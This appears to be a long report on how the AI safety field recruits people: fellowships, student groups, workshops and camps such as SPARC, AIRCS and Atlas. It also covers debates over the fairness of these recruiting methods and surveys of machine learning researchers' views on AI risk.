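The evidence from hiring is more direct, but it is anecdotal. Topaz and colleagues report that research vacancies often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while vacancies for other roles may attract hundreds of applicants, of whom only zero to five are qualified. They draw on their own hiring and about 30 conversations with senior people, and do not name the organisations. 80,000 Hours similarly reports that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) received thousands of applications for a fellowship, but only a few from qualified people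 for a job helping to run it.

To the objection that a few of those hundreds of applicants could surely do the job, Topaz and colleagues reply that outside professionals can handle finance, law and personnel, but a programme manager needs commitment to the cause and enough knowledge of AI safety to spot opportunities. *AI safety is maturing*, a separate investigation, reports that several participants think a competent senior professional can acquire that knowledge in weeks, whereas professional judgement takes years. If they are right, employers could relieve much of the shortage by hiring experienced outsiders and teaching them about AI safety. Pay may also contribute to the shortage, since 80,000 Hours says the median field-building job pays less than the median technical one.

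The post by Topaz and colleagues also advertises a remedy, the Generator Residency, a three-month programme for 15 to 30 generalists run by Kairos and Constellation, so the two organisations have an interest in the post's conclusion. But MATS acted on a similar view when it added a track for founders and field-builders in autumn 2026, and 80,000 Hours reports that leaders across the field find good field-builders very hard to hire.

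A shortage of generalists would also hold back researchers. Fellowships need people to run them, and a mentor who has to organise everything can supervise fewer fellows. 80,000 Hours adds that the field has many people early in their careers and few seasoned managers, so experienced staff sometimes have to manage when they would be more useful doing something else.

### Whom do the filters miss?

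The talent pipeline favours people who do well on its tests, and some critics think it has become too narrow. Clay (2025), in *AI Safety's Talent Pipeline is Over-optimised for Researchers*, objected that it was built around one kind of career. Topaz and colleagues add that fellowships are better at steering people with several career options into research than at producing researchers who remain open to other work.

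Independent thinkers have a related problem, because unusual ideas are harder to score than a familiar CV. MATS's scoring formula marks down experience in distant subjects. In its records, a reference from an AI safety organisation counted for more than any other kind, which helps people who already have contacts in the field. In three rounds, a standard coding test predicted who got in, but its scores barely correlated with mentors' later ratings. Few low scorers got in, so the test may still help sort the whole applicant pool, but the MATS analysis recommends dropping it or giving it less weight.

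For mid-career people, the main difficulty is often practical. ARENA pays for travel, housing and food but gives no stipend, so a participant with a mortgage has to go several weeks without a salary. Earlier rounds drew heavily on mid-career software engineers, but only one of the 26 people who finished the spring 2026 round was working as a software engineer when it began. Twelve held or were studying for doctorates.

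The programmes reply that they look beyond conventional credentials. MATS encourages technical researchers with no background in machine learning to apply, SPAR takes people who have never done research, and BlueDot Impact promises that its *Technical AI Safety Project* will bet on "drive and ambition, not CVs". Part-time courses and BlueDot's career-change grants also make the move easier for people with jobs. However, the programmes' statements show more about who may apply than about who gets in.

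A more practical defence is that MATS cannot give 2,203 people a long interview, so it needs some way to shorten the list. A different method might not choose better. In the four rounds before summer 2026, mentors' average ratings of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10, even when MATS moved part of the review from individual mentors to a central process. The analysis concludes that the quality of the applicants matters more than the scoring system. But only admitted fellows receive ratings, so the ratings cannot show how many good researchers MATS turned away. To find out, MATS would have to follow the careers of rejected applicants or admit a few people whom its scores would have excluded.

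## How do student groups, workshops and retreats recruit people?

Many people who apply to fellowships such as MATS first took AI safety seriously at a student group, a summer camp or a retreat. Most of these events are short, intense and free to attend. The organisers teach some material, but several think the conversations between classes matter more.

### Why organisers favour meeting in person

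Asya Bergal, the Coefficient Giving grantmaker, explained the reasoning in a 2026 forum post that urges more people to take up field-building. Someone who reads about AI safety online may think about it abstractly. Bergal suspects that spending time with others at the same career stage makes changing careers feel like a real possibility, though she calls this speculation from anecdotes. She also thinks newcomers benefit from talking one-on-one with professionals. In her experience, an event can influence people without being exceptionally good, whereas most blogs and videos never reach a large audience.

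Spending heavily on each participant can also persuade people. Aric Floyd, who now works on videos for 80,000 Hours, told Bergal that the resources per attendee at Icecone, a 2022 workshop on AI risk, were "kind of absurd". He took this as a costly signal, one that is credible because it is expensive to send. He reasoned that if the organisers would spend that much on him, they must think he in particular should work on the problem. He left convinced that he should do something about AI risk with his life.

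The spending is good evidence of what the organisers believed, but weaker evidence that they were right about him, especially when donors have a great deal of money, as they did for most of 2022.

### Camps for school pupils

SPARC, the Summer Program in Applied Rationality and Cognition, takes mathematically gifted American high school students, many of whom have won olympiads. Five AI researchers and safety advocates, including Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, founded it in 2012. Davey (2018) reports in *Teaching Today's AI Students To Be Tomorrow's Ethical Leaders* that they invited 30 to 35 students for two weeks each summer. In 2016 and 2017 they held more than ten classes on machine learning, AI safety and threats to humanity's survival.

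SPARC's director, Yan Zhang, thought the program's students rarely needed more mathematics. He taught social skills instead and sometimes led improvisation games. In 2017 the staff made half of the classes optional, and students still filled them. The founders had noticed that conversations after class often had more effect than the class itself, so they scheduled one-on-one time and group discussions. According to SPARC, an average day has three seminars in the morning, electives and other activities in the afternoon, and a speaker in the evening.

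A former student writes in *SPARC applications are now live* that people around the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) started SPARC to interest mathematics students in effective altruism and AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. SPARC's aims later broadened. Zhang told Davey that the staff discuss effective altruism with students but don't push them into it, or into AI.

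The funders hoped for some influence of this kind. The Future of Life Institute's *Summer Program in Applied Rationality and Cognition* records a grant of $88,050, which the applicants justified by the need for thoughtful, safety-conscious people in the next generation of AI researchers. Open Philanthropy gave $560,000 over two years and was especially interested in the chance that students would learn about effective altruism. With 30 to 35 students a year, Open Philanthropy's grant alone comes to between $8,000 and $9,300 per student.

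The European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR) began as a European version of SPARC. According to ESPR's *FAQ*, about 30 people aged 16 to 19 spend ten days with a dozen staff at a house in Somerset, England. Tuition, food and lodging are free.

The example day that ESPR publishes has no class on AI, although Davey called ESPR "explicitly focused on AI risk". The day starts at 9:30 with a class on how to change one's beliefs in response to new evidence. Later classes cover what stops talented people from carrying out ambitious plans, how to notice manipulative rhetoric, and how people mislead with statistics. In the late afternoon students run their own activities, such as Frisbee or a theorem in logic, and the day ends with mathematics at midnight. Former students consistently say that the classes "aren't the point" and mention the other people and the atmosphere instead. If ESPR leads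 people into AI safety, it probably does so mainly through the people they meet.

### CFAR and MIRI

CFAR taught similar material to adults at workshops it describes as intensive retreats of four and a half days. On the first evening, according to CFAR's *Sample schedule*, participants list problems in their lives that they want to solve, and in later sessions they try techniques on those problems. In one technique, "double crux", two people who disagree look for a question whose answer would change both their minds.

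The ordinary CFAR workshops were about reasoning in general, but the research institute MIRI used CFAR's material as the opening stage of a programme about AI. This programme, the MIRI Summer Fellows Program, started in 2015, and MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016) describes the second round. Fourteen people, ranging from undergraduates to start-up founders and assistant professors, attended for 16 days. They had a four-day CFAR retreat, a two-day course on MIRI's research, and three days of working on research problems together. The last three days included forecasting practice and individual meetings with MIRI's researchers.

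MIRI said the programme's main purpose was to develop skills, but it also hired one full-time and two part-time researchers from the 2015 round. One participant in an early round doubted that anyone had gained new skills, and thought that new ideas, persuasion and personal connections were enough to explain the hires. A defender replied that producing even one excellent researcher who would otherwise have done something else made the programme a great success.

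From February 2018, MIRI and CFAR also ran shorter, more frequent workshops called AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS). MIRI wrote in 2019 that one took place about every two months, while a staff member later said there were around nine a year, with about 15 participants each.

The organisers of MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists* workshops looked for recruits in technical communities whose way of thinking seemed suited to the problem, such as functional programmers, who build software out of mathematical functions. MIRI promised to pay for everything, including flights from anywhere in the world. Participants stayed for four days in a former bed-and-breakfast in Bodega Bay, on the coast north of San Francisco. Their days were filled with talks, classes, discussions and walks, and their evenings with games, night hikes or more discussion.

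*AIRCS workshop how I failed to be recruited at MIRI* is a participant's account by Arthur, a former postdoctoral researcher in computer science. Sessions lasted 70 minutes, with 20-minute breaks. Staff taught participants in small groups and kept changing the groups so that everyone met. Many sessions had little to do with AI. Participants learned CFAR's techniques and did several rounds of "circling", an exercise in which people sit together and describe what they are feeling.

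In one of the AI sessions, Anna Salamon of CFAR asked participants to list reasons thinking about AI risk might be a bad idea. One answer was that it might help someone build dangerous AI sooner. In another session, Buck Shlegeris, then a recruiter for MIRI, compared the computing power of brains and supercomputers. The comparison suggested that machines able to simulate a human brain already existed or soon would. He asked what was wrong with the argument. Arthur thought almost everything was wrong with it, because computing power alone doesn't produce a working program, but he couldn't find an easy way to say so.

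AIRCS was also part of MIRI's hiring process. Arthur had applied for a job, passed two interviews and done a paid two-day programming task. MIRI rejected him about half a week after the workshop. Shlegeris confirmed in a reply that the workshop had been the deciding factor. He had guessed beforehand that Arthur knew too little about AI safety to join immediately, but thought him talented enough to be worth the risk. Salamon added that the staff hoped participants would go on to a range of AI safety careers, not only jobs at MIRI.

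An employer can learn much more about someone from four days together than from an interview. But the arrangement also made it awkward for Arthur to be open about his problems, since the biggest was that he needed a job. He was glad he had gone, but he left without knowing what he could concretely do about AI safety or why the staff thought the danger was so great. This is only one person's account, and Shlegeris thought Arthur had misunderstood some of what people said. Still, it suggests that a general workshop can leave out the information a newcomer most needs to make a decision.

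### Bootcamps, AI Safety Camp and Icecone

Other organisers gave participants more practical work. AI Safety Camp, which began in 2018, forms small teams around a research question. At the early camps, teams prepared remotely, then worked together in person for about ten days. The camp later moved online and became more like SPAR than a retreat.

Redwood Research ran two bootcamps in Berkeley. MLAB taught machine learning engineering, much as ARENA does now. REMIX taught mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its answers. Newcomers at both spent weeks in contact with Redwood's staff, and some of them later worked at Redwood. Max Nadeau, then a Harvard student, had three weeks to learn the MLAB material before helping to teach it. He had planned to spend three days in the Bay Area but stayed for six weeks. The teaching led to an internship at Redwood,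 where he got to know a Coefficient Giving grantmaker who later offered him a job.

Icecone was closer to AIRCS, but senior people from across the field attended. Ryan Kidd, who came from Australia, met Shlegeris there, along with Holden Karnofsky and Ajeya Cotra, who were both then at Open Philanthropy. A newcomer could therefore talk to researchers and potential funders in the same few days. Kidd says the workshop gave him the confidence to expand MATS, which he has co-led since late 2022.

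### University groups

Workshops often rely on student groups to find participants. The groups also have much longer than workshops do to get to know people. In Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey of people in or near the field, respondents named university groups more often than any other influence on their careers.

In the reading group at MIT AI Alignment, experienced teaching assistants lead small weekly sections. Gabriel Wu, who now works on alignment at OpenAI, joined Harvard's group when it was seven to ten people who met every week in a dining hall to talk about threats to humanity's survival. The group, now called the AI Safety Student Team, later ran a reading course on AI safety and held retreats with its MIT counterpart, where students could meet professional researchers.

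Older members also helped newer ones get more involved. Wu remembers that they reminded him to apply for things and seemed to believe in him. He thinks this made him much more likely to attend REMIX. He then became the group's director after others graduated.

This turnover is also the groups' main weakness. 80,000 Hours believes a university group can greatly increase the number of students who enter the field, but warns that groups "easily fall apart without strong organisers". Student organisers have a few years at most before they graduate, and the best ones may leave sooner for an internship.

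Kairos, which runs SPAR, tries to strengthen student groups. Its Pathfinder Fellowship gives student organisers training and mentorship, and it also gives groups advice and money. According to 80,000 Hours, most Pathfinder fellows so far have gone on to research, even though their experience suited them to field-building. That is a good result if the aim is to produce researchers, but it does less to relieve the shortage of people to run programmes, and Kairos has to keep training new organisers.

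### Three careers

For her 2026 post, Bergal asked several people whose work she thought was important how they had come to do it. Their accounts show how one event can lead to another.

Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, found LessWrong at 14 and went to the ESPR camp at 17 or 18. He credits the camp with ideas about ambition and clear thinking, and with his first personal ties to the community. At Cambridge he made friends in the effective altruism group, but he still expected to go into finance. A call with 80,000 Hours persuaded him to try AI safety before he was sure he wanted to do it for life. In 2020 he nearly accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street. He did three safety internships instead, and then Anthropic hired him.

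Adam Kaufman had worried about very intelligent machines since he was young, but thought nobody would build one in his lifetime. At Harvard he joined the safety group's reading group and made most of his close friends there. He met Shlegeris, by then at Redwood, at a retreat for the Harvard and MIT groups. Kaufman thinks a conversation they had in a hot tub probably led to his current job. He joined MATS with Redwood as his host, took time off from university, and has worked at Redwood since.

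Kidd helped run an effective altruism group at the University of Queensland while doing a doctorate in physics. He took the first AI Safety Fundamentals course, made two unsuccessful applications to research institutes, and then joined the MATS pilot. During the programme he sent an organiser a document on how to improve it, and the organisers invited him to join them. He ranks the university group as his most important influence, Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* second and Icecone third.

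These stories are good evidence of how recruitment can happen. Nanda's is also some evidence of what would have happened otherwise, because he nearly took a specific job in another industry. Other people described smaller effects. Catherine Brewer, who now works at Coefficient Giving, guessed that friends at Oxford had led her to take AI safety seriously perhaps six months earlier, though this led to a useful summer fellowship. An event that redirects one 40-year career adds as much working time as one that brings 80 people into the field six months early. Six months could still be valuable if dangerous AI is only a few years away.

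The stories cannot show how often such events succeed. Bergal says she cherry-picked them to some extent, and she chose people whose work she already admired. That leaves out Arthur and anyone who attended Icecone and then went back to an old job. Her employer funds much of this work, and two of the people she quotes are her colleagues. Many of those she quotes were interested in AI before they attended any event, so some might have entered the field later anyway.

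Credit is also hard to divide. Kaufman says that the student group, the retreat conversation and his time at Redwood each made a difference. If the organisers of all three count him as a success, their combined total includes him three times. Chance also played a part. Nadeau calls his invitation to Impact Generator, a small workshop series in 2022, "extremely random", but at the workshops he got the offer to teach at MLAB. Organisers can create more opportunities for people to meet, but they can't predict which meetings will matter.

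### Why some of the workshops stopped

The pandemic interrupted the residential workshops. MIRI held its last AIRCS workshops in late 2019 and early 2020, and by 2023 it had no plans for more. It also had less reason to look for mathematicians and programmers once it had shifted from technical research to advocacy.

CFAR stopped its workshops for nearly three years, then announced four near Prague in 2022. After another break, it held a pilot in California in November 2025 (CFAR, *November 2025 workshop pilot program*) and a second near Austin in January. *Upcoming CFAR Workshop* (Davis_Kingsley and pregreene, 2026) announced another for autumn 2026.

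Icecone and Impact Generator both took place in 2022, before FTX collapsed and funding became scarcer. The shortage probably made such expensive events harder to repeat, though organisers may have had other reasons to stop. Bergal warns that the same events might not work as well today, but she still thinks the general approach works. Kairos has begun running workshops for promising young people, and Bergal would like more retreats where students can meet professionals.

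## Which recruiting methods are fair to the people recruited?

Retreats can change people's plans because participants spend several days away from home among friendly, confident people who agree with one another, and critics object to them for the same reason. Critics of student groups, retreats and school programmes complain that inexperienced organisers give one-sided arguments, that friendship and money put pressure on recruits, that some recruits are too young, and that organisers hide what an event is for. Most of the critics came through effective altruism (EA) groups, which have led many students into AI safety.

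Hawking (2022), in *Bad omens in current community building*, suggested avoiding any practice that many people would find creepy if they knew about it. This rule of thumb fits all four complaints. Persuasion that works only while the recruit is unaware of it is hard to defend. But people differ in what they find creepy, so each complaint also needs its own standard.

### One-sided arguments

In *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, Banerjee (2023) explained why he resigned as president of Columbia University's EA group. Three months after getting involved, he went to San Francisco for a conference and a retreat. Almost everyone he met at the retreat told him AI safety was the most important problem. He had no time to look up counterarguments and went home convinced. Months later, after reading some critics of the movement, he decided he had been "duped".

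By then Banerjee had recruited others in much the same way. In the last week of an introductory course, he asked five participants which problem they thought most pressing. Two chose AI safety, though neither had any background in AI. He urged those two to apply for conferences and workshops and did not follow up with the other three. He now thinks he should have helped the two examine their reasons.

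One of Hawking's friends had a similar experience as a participant in an introductory course. In the first session, the organisers invited criticism and thanked him for his, but they gave him no satisfying answer and built the later sessions on the claims he doubted. Hawking blames the organisers' incentives. They were trying to produce "highly engaged" members, who are easy to count, and someone who readily agrees becomes one sooner than someone who argues. The doubters leave, the organisers rarely learn why, and the field loses people who are good at finding mistakes.

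A fair course should leave participants able to state the strongest objection to the organisers' view, and organisers should admit when they can't answer one. Organisers don't have to be experts to do this. In 2023 some field-builders suggested simple methods, such as asking a participant to summarise an argument and then attack it, and reading the texts together in meetings because people skim them at home. They conceded that some people may do useful safety work without understanding the whole case for it. That is a reasonable defence of hiring an engineer whose work others can check, but a student choosing a career needs to understand the case.

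Banerjee offers a good reply to his own complaint. He suspects he overestimates how much organisers influence people, since most people who become highly engaged already held similar views. If he is right, the courses mislead fewer people than he feared, though they may still drive doubters away.

Organisers can also pass on mistakes unintentionally. Hazem Hassan, who revived the EA club at the University of Pennsylvania, was moved by a study in which sceptical forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 7.6%. According to 34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (2026), the forecast covered two outcomes: AI kills more than half of humanity, or the world's average happiness score falls below four out of ten. Hassan described it as a one-in-13 chance of killing half of everybody, which leaves out the milder outcome. He was talking to a reporter,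 but a new member who heard the same description would probably not notice the error.

### Friendship and money

At the retreat and later events, people rewarded Banerjee socially for saying that he cared about AI safety and was a longtermist, someone who gives great weight to the interests of future generations. When he began to doubt both, he found he had to justify himself, while people who agreed with the group did not. Hawking sensibly holds that free pizza at a discussion group is fine, but that nobody should have to profess a belief to get respect and friends. By that standard, a student who decides against AI safety should be as welcome the following week as before.

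The head of the university groups team at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) replied to Banerjee that retreats give people time to think about large decisions and let them meet others who have already made such decisions. The team head rejected the idea that retreats work mainly by weakening people's judgement, but agreed that participants should have other communities to go back to. Those communities are a useful safeguard for people who have heard only one opinion for five days.

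The argument about money intensified after Nitasha Tiku's Washington Post report, which appeared in the Anchorage Daily News as *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023). Tiku wrote that Open Philanthropy had spent nearly half a billion dollars developing people to work against rogue AI. Its new fellowship paid student leaders up to $80,000 a year, plus up to $100,000 for their groups' expenses.

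An Open Philanthropy employee replied in the comments on *Washington Post article about EA university groups* that less than 5% of the total, or under $25 million over eight years, had gone to student groups, courses and the like. The employee said the $80,000 was for someone who took a gap year to organise full-time in an expensive city, and that most organisers got far less. One typical group's budget was about $7,500, including $2,800 for food and $3,000 for the annual retreat.

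That answers the charge that student groups in general had plenty of money, but it doesn't settle whether a student should be paid to recruit other students, who may assume the organiser is a volunteer. Banerjee called his own pay "outrageous" and thought it had not made him take the role more seriously. He suggested paying only organisers who needed the money, or cutting the rate to something like $15 an hour. CEA's head of university groups, who had worked several part-time jobs as a student, said a stipend had freed time to run a group. Paying according to need would still support such organisers, but CEA found need hard to check and instead made its stipends opt-in. Recruits could also better judge an organiser's advice if they knew about the pay.

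### The Atlas Fellowship

The largest sums per person went to school pupils. *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship* (2022) announced a $50,000 scholarship and a free summer programme for about 100 people aged 14 to 19. The money came from Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund, which FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried had set up. Each had given $5 million by July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Atlas Fellowship*.

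The founders thought that talented teenagers wasted time trying to impress university admissions officers, and that money and good company would free them to work on important problems. Fellows who defended the award pointed out that most large scholarships must be spent on tuition, whereas this one could pay for research, tutors or travel to conferences. Teenagers can seldom afford these on their own.

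In 2022, 111 fellows from 18 countries attended five 11-day programmes beside the Berkeley campus, according to Atlas Fellowship's *November 2023 Update* (2023) and the website that carried it. The first $10 million works out to about $90,000 per fellow, though some of it may have paid for later work. *Atlas Fellowship why do 100 high schoolers need $50k each* gave a similar figure, $80,000 to $90,000, and asked why Atlas needed such awards when the SPARC and ESPR camps attracted talented pupils without them. Both camps had run for nearly a decade, and many of their former students had gone on to leading universities.

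Atlas also offered $500 to anyone whose nominee was admitted. When a reader of *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship* worried that this would encourage glowing references for weak candidates, an organiser replied that nominations only publicised the programme and played no part in admissions. The reward still gave a teacher or friend a financial reason to steer a child towards the programme.

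A family could easily have misunderstood what Atlas was offering. *Perse students chosen for groundbreaking US education project*, an article about four pupils at a British school, described a course on solving global problems and a scholarship to cover future university tuition. One pupil was in Year 11, so about 15 or 16. An Atlas co-founder said the money was for educational purposes only, while fellows valued being free to spend it on things other than tuition. Open Philanthropy classed a later grant to Atlas as support for growing the community that works on global catastrophic risks. Atlas did not conceal the topic, since it listed risks from advanced AI among its subjects and announced a special focus on AI for 2023. But a parent who read only the school's article would not have learned that the funder hoped to build a field.

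Former fellows describe different experiences. Evan Osgood told 34th Street Magazine that a class taught by alignment researchers had convinced him the problem was serious. He now studies security attacks on language models at Penn and works for a charity that helps Ukrainian refugees. Samuel Ratnam attended Atlas and Non-Trivial, another programme for school pupils that Coefficient Giving funds. He said that Non-Trivial's worksheets felt as though they "indoctrinate you into an ideology". He later returned as a facilitator and tried to convince others, and he now does alignment research.

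Ratnam's case shows a weakness in judging recruiting by whether recruits approve of it afterwards. Successful recruiting changes the values people judge it by, so most of those who stay will approve. People who left are better witnesses. One of them, a former fellow whom the magazine calls Alice, says that on the last night an instructor took her aside to argue that biology might explain why men succeed more often in logical fields. He set a timer and told her she could rejoin the party when it went off. By then she was crying. Two other men also challenged her beliefs during the programme, and afterwards she limited her contact with the community. This is one person's account, but if it is accurate, the instructor treated a school pupil badly, whatever the merits of his argument.

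A programme for minors should meet a higher standard than one for adults. Parents should know what the funders hope their child will go on to do, the award should not depend on the pupil's opinions, and staff should stop contacting a pupil when asked. Atlas chose fellows for ability, curiosity and initiative, and it does not seem to have required them to hold any particular belief to receive the money. Even so, a 16-year-old who has just received $50,000 may find it hard to tell the people who gave it that they are wrong.

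### After FTX

FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a court later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. Atlas had named the Future Fund as a donor, but its fellows could hardly have known about the fraud. Open Philanthropy then gave Atlas another $1.8 million, and $2 million more in 2023, according to its *Atlas Fellowship* grant list. The scholarship fell to $10,000.

Atlas closed in November 2023. Its co-founder Jonas Vollmer had hoped to reach hundreds of pupils a year, but funders were unlikely to pay for that any longer. He also said the programme had worked less well than he had hoped. He and other staff thought they would do more good by working on AI safety themselves, because AI was advancing so fast.

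The effect on university groups is harder to measure. Leong (2024) asked EA Forum readers how the FTX collapse had affected these groups, and figures from the Netherlands showed a 27% drop in completions of the introductory EA course, from 291 in 2022 to 212 in 2023. The scandal is an obvious explanation, but the figures cover only one country, and separate AI safety groups were spreading at about the same time and may have drawn some students away.

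Some members had already disliked the spending. *EA culture is special; we should proceed with intentionality* warned that it would give the movement a reputation for frivolity and attract the wrong people. The collapse forced organisers to make some of the cuts these critics wanted, whether or not they agreed with the criticism.

### What organisers should disclose

Hawking's most concrete complaints are about things students did not know. Some organisers introduced EA by reading from prepared scripts, and some recorded details of private conversations in a contact database without asking. One organiser admitted that they would "kind of want to" play a series of moves if it could turn a new undergraduate into an AI safety researcher. Organisers can easily fix the database problem by asking students which opportunities they want to hear about, telling them what the group records, and deleting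 it on request.

How much an invitation should reveal is a harder question. In September 2022 Gabriel Mukobi, who had founded Stanford AI Alignment that summer, emailed student mailing lists about a seminar on AI safety and offered free bubble tea. Tiku reports in the Anchorage Daily News that he did not mention EA or longtermism. He did mention human extinction, so the subject was clear. Many people worry about AI without belonging to EA, and a safety group has no duty to present itself as part of that movement. The omission matters more if EA also provides the group's funding, reading list and retreats.

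Mukobi had also written publicly that his group would put students first and avoid targeted outreach to "unaligned AI professors". He wanted to protect the group's reputation in a field that some people distrusted. But professors who disagreed were the people on campus best able to test the group's arguments.

General EA groups have a different problem, because many begin with global poverty and end with AI. Banerjee describes the Columbia course, in a sketch he admits is exaggerated, as moving from effective charities to animal welfare to the end of the world. At Penn's first meeting, Hassan compared the cost of training a guide dog with the cost of surgery to prevent blindness, although the magazine reports that young members of the movement now work almost exclusively on AI. Crystal Lin, a former co-president of the University of Toronto's club, found it hard to introduce the ideas without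 also telling students which careers to choose, and she resigned because she disliked how "instrumental" she felt.

Before people commit time to an event, they should know who is paying for it and what the organisers hope they will do afterwards. An introductory talk on charity can meet this standard with a sentence saying that many members now work on AI.

### Recruitment and power

In 2024 Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that greatly increase its power, whatever its members' motives. His examples include recruiting school and university students, raising large sums, seeking influence in governments and companies, and favouring people worried about AI for jobs and grants. He thought the community did this more than most advocacy groups because it judges actions by their consequences,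 feels unusual urgency, and focuses on a narrow elite.

Ngo did not call this wrong, since nobody achieves anything without some power, but he warned that people resist anyone who seems to be gathering it. Outsiders cannot check a group's motives, and a selfish group would make many of the same moves. He expected the struggles to become fiercer as more people understood how valuable control over AI was. He advised the community to inform the public and to value general competence above existing concern about AI. He also advised it to give up the idea that it must personally ensure a good outcome, because people who believe that will try to control others.

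The most substantial objection was that there is no single community to accuse. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, said that his group tried to build neutral institutions and that some parts of the field were actively working against others. Open Philanthropy was not allowed to fund Lightcone. Ngo answered that insiders always overestimate how divided they are, as members of neighbouring Christian denominations do, and that the factions still work together on issues such as legislation. Another reader accepted the description but concluded that the community should get better at winning power struggles.

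Habryka's point is a good reason not to blame the whole field for one group's methods. It is a weaker defense of the student groups, because dozens of them had the same main funder. Ngo's argument matters particularly to recruits, since they may find that they have joined one side of a political fight. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. Ngo predicted this kind of backlash, though Sacks has launched his own political fund and has reasons to attack his opponents.

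### Urgency and ordinary recruiting

Defenders of intensive outreach argue that if advanced AI could kill a large part of humanity within a decade or two, every capable person who joins late is a serious loss, which outweighs a few awkward conversations. Many recruits are also glad to have found the work.

Urgency is a good reason to move quickly with people who are already convinced. It can't justify leaving out the objections, because newcomers need them to judge whether the matter is urgent. Urgency also counts against recruiting children, because a 16-year-old will usually need years of study before doing useful research. Atlas's staff gave the speed of AI progress as a reason to stop.

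The comparison with ordinary recruiting is a stronger defence. Banks and consulting firms visit the same campuses with free food, well-paid internships, rehearsed pitches and databases of candidates, and they rarely ask students to consider whether the job is worth doing. A reading group that spends an evening on objections seems scrupulous by comparison. Other student societies are generous too. One person who replied to Hawking had collected more than 50 free books at university events, mostly on politics, economics and philosophy.

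But a student knows what a bank wants and can turn it down without feeling guilty. AI safety organisers appeal to conscience, and their message can be frightening. Hassan says worrying about AI has made him less happy about the far future, and he compares the experience to believing the whole world has cancer. People who ask for that kind of commitment owe recruits more candour than a bank does. Organisers also already have an answer in mind, unlike a good careers adviser, who starts from what the student wants.

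CEA has made some reforms along these lines. It interviews would-be organisers and puts counterarguments to them. In 2023 it said that one of the most common reasons for refusing to support a group was that the organisers agreed with the ideas without understanding them. It also began paying stipends in full only at the end of term, once organisers had met its requirements, and started a mentoring programme for new groups. It had few people to check the results, and at one point the equivalent of about one and a half full-time staff looked after roughly 100 groups. A reply to Banerjee argued that AI safety had grown large enough to need a separate movement, which would let EA groups go back to asking how to do the most good. Groups with AI safety in their name also make their purpose clear from the start.

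In the continuing dispute over EA groups, hbesceli (2026) complains in *My disagreements with CEA’s approach to stewarding EA* that CEA still puts growth first and that the movement has become more ideological and less interested in finding the truth. Most of the evidence on either side comes from organisers and from the few people who left and wrote about it. To hear from the rest, Hawking suggested offering pizza to people who dropped out of a course and asking them why they left.

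## Can established machine learning researchers be persuaded?

Most people who come through student groups and retreats still need years of training. Field-builders can also approach established machine learning researchers, who already have the skills. These researchers can start useful work within months, supervise beginners and make the subject respectable to colleagues. A professor who moves a group of six into safety research adds as many workers as six newcomers, so outreach to professors could fail most of the time and still be worth the effort.

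Newcomers who join because they fear a catastrophe usually care about the problem, but some never become good researchers, and all of them need mentors, who are scarce. Established researchers have the skill, but they are probably expensive to redirect, as Myers found with medical scientists. Many will decline funding for safety work, and others may accept it and carry on much as before.

### How worried are researchers already?

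Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes the fourth survey. AI Impacts emailed 19,874 people who had published in six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. They answered in December 2024, but AI Impacts didn't publish the results until September 2026, so the results are old for a subject that changes this fast.

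In the AI Impacts survey, researchers estimated how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. On one version of the question, the median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18%. Across three versions, 51% of researchers put the chance at 10% or more. The survey also found that 72% wanted more AI safety research. By comparison, in February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields gave a median of 25% for the period up to 2100.

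The researchers disagreed about which pace of AI development would make them most optimistic, with 34% choosing faster than now, 34% slower, and 29% the current pace. A poll by the news site Cybernews in early October 2026 found that almost 40% wanted development of the most advanced systems to slow down, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The poll had only 103 respondents, so it is weak evidence of any change.

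Critics doubt that the AI Impacts figures measure real worry. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how the 2023 survey framed its questions about extinction. Question wording does matter. When a different study asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, only 3% named existential risk, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad. As Portfolio points out, the two results are compatible, because someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about other things. But field-builders who expect half of all machine learning researchers to be alarmed will be disappointed.

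Worried people may also be more likely to answer. Suppose that a share c of all researchers are worried and that they are k times as likely to reply as the rest. The survey will then show a share

s = kc / (kc + 1 − c)

In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered what would follow if researchers who saw a risk of at least 10% were three times as likely to respond to the survey as those who didn't. The 40% who gave that answer in 2023 would then represent only about 20% of the field. On the same assumption, the 51% in the 2024 survey would represent about 26%. Even after this large correction, there would still be thousands of researchers who might listen.

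### Conversations and readings

The best evidence on what happens when someone raises the subject directly comes from Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, who interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. Of these, 92 were chosen from submissions to the NeurIPS and ICML conferences. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, which released the first 11 interviews, describes paid Zoom calls of 40 to 60 minutes, arranged by cold email.

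Gates asked researchers to imagine an AI chief executive with instructions to maximise profit without exploiting anyone. Nobody knows how to fully express such wishes in mathematics, so the system might pursue something its designers didn't intend. At some point in the conversation, 55 of the 97 called this argument valid. Those who disagreed often said that developers would solve the problem in the normal course of their work, that testing would catch it, or that people have conflicting aims too.

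Fewer were ready to work on alignment. Of 55 people who answered a question about this, 13 were potentially interested, and almost all of the 13 first needed to learn more, or wanted a specific research question or some incentive. Gates asked the question less often of people who had rejected the arguments, so the true share was probably lower.

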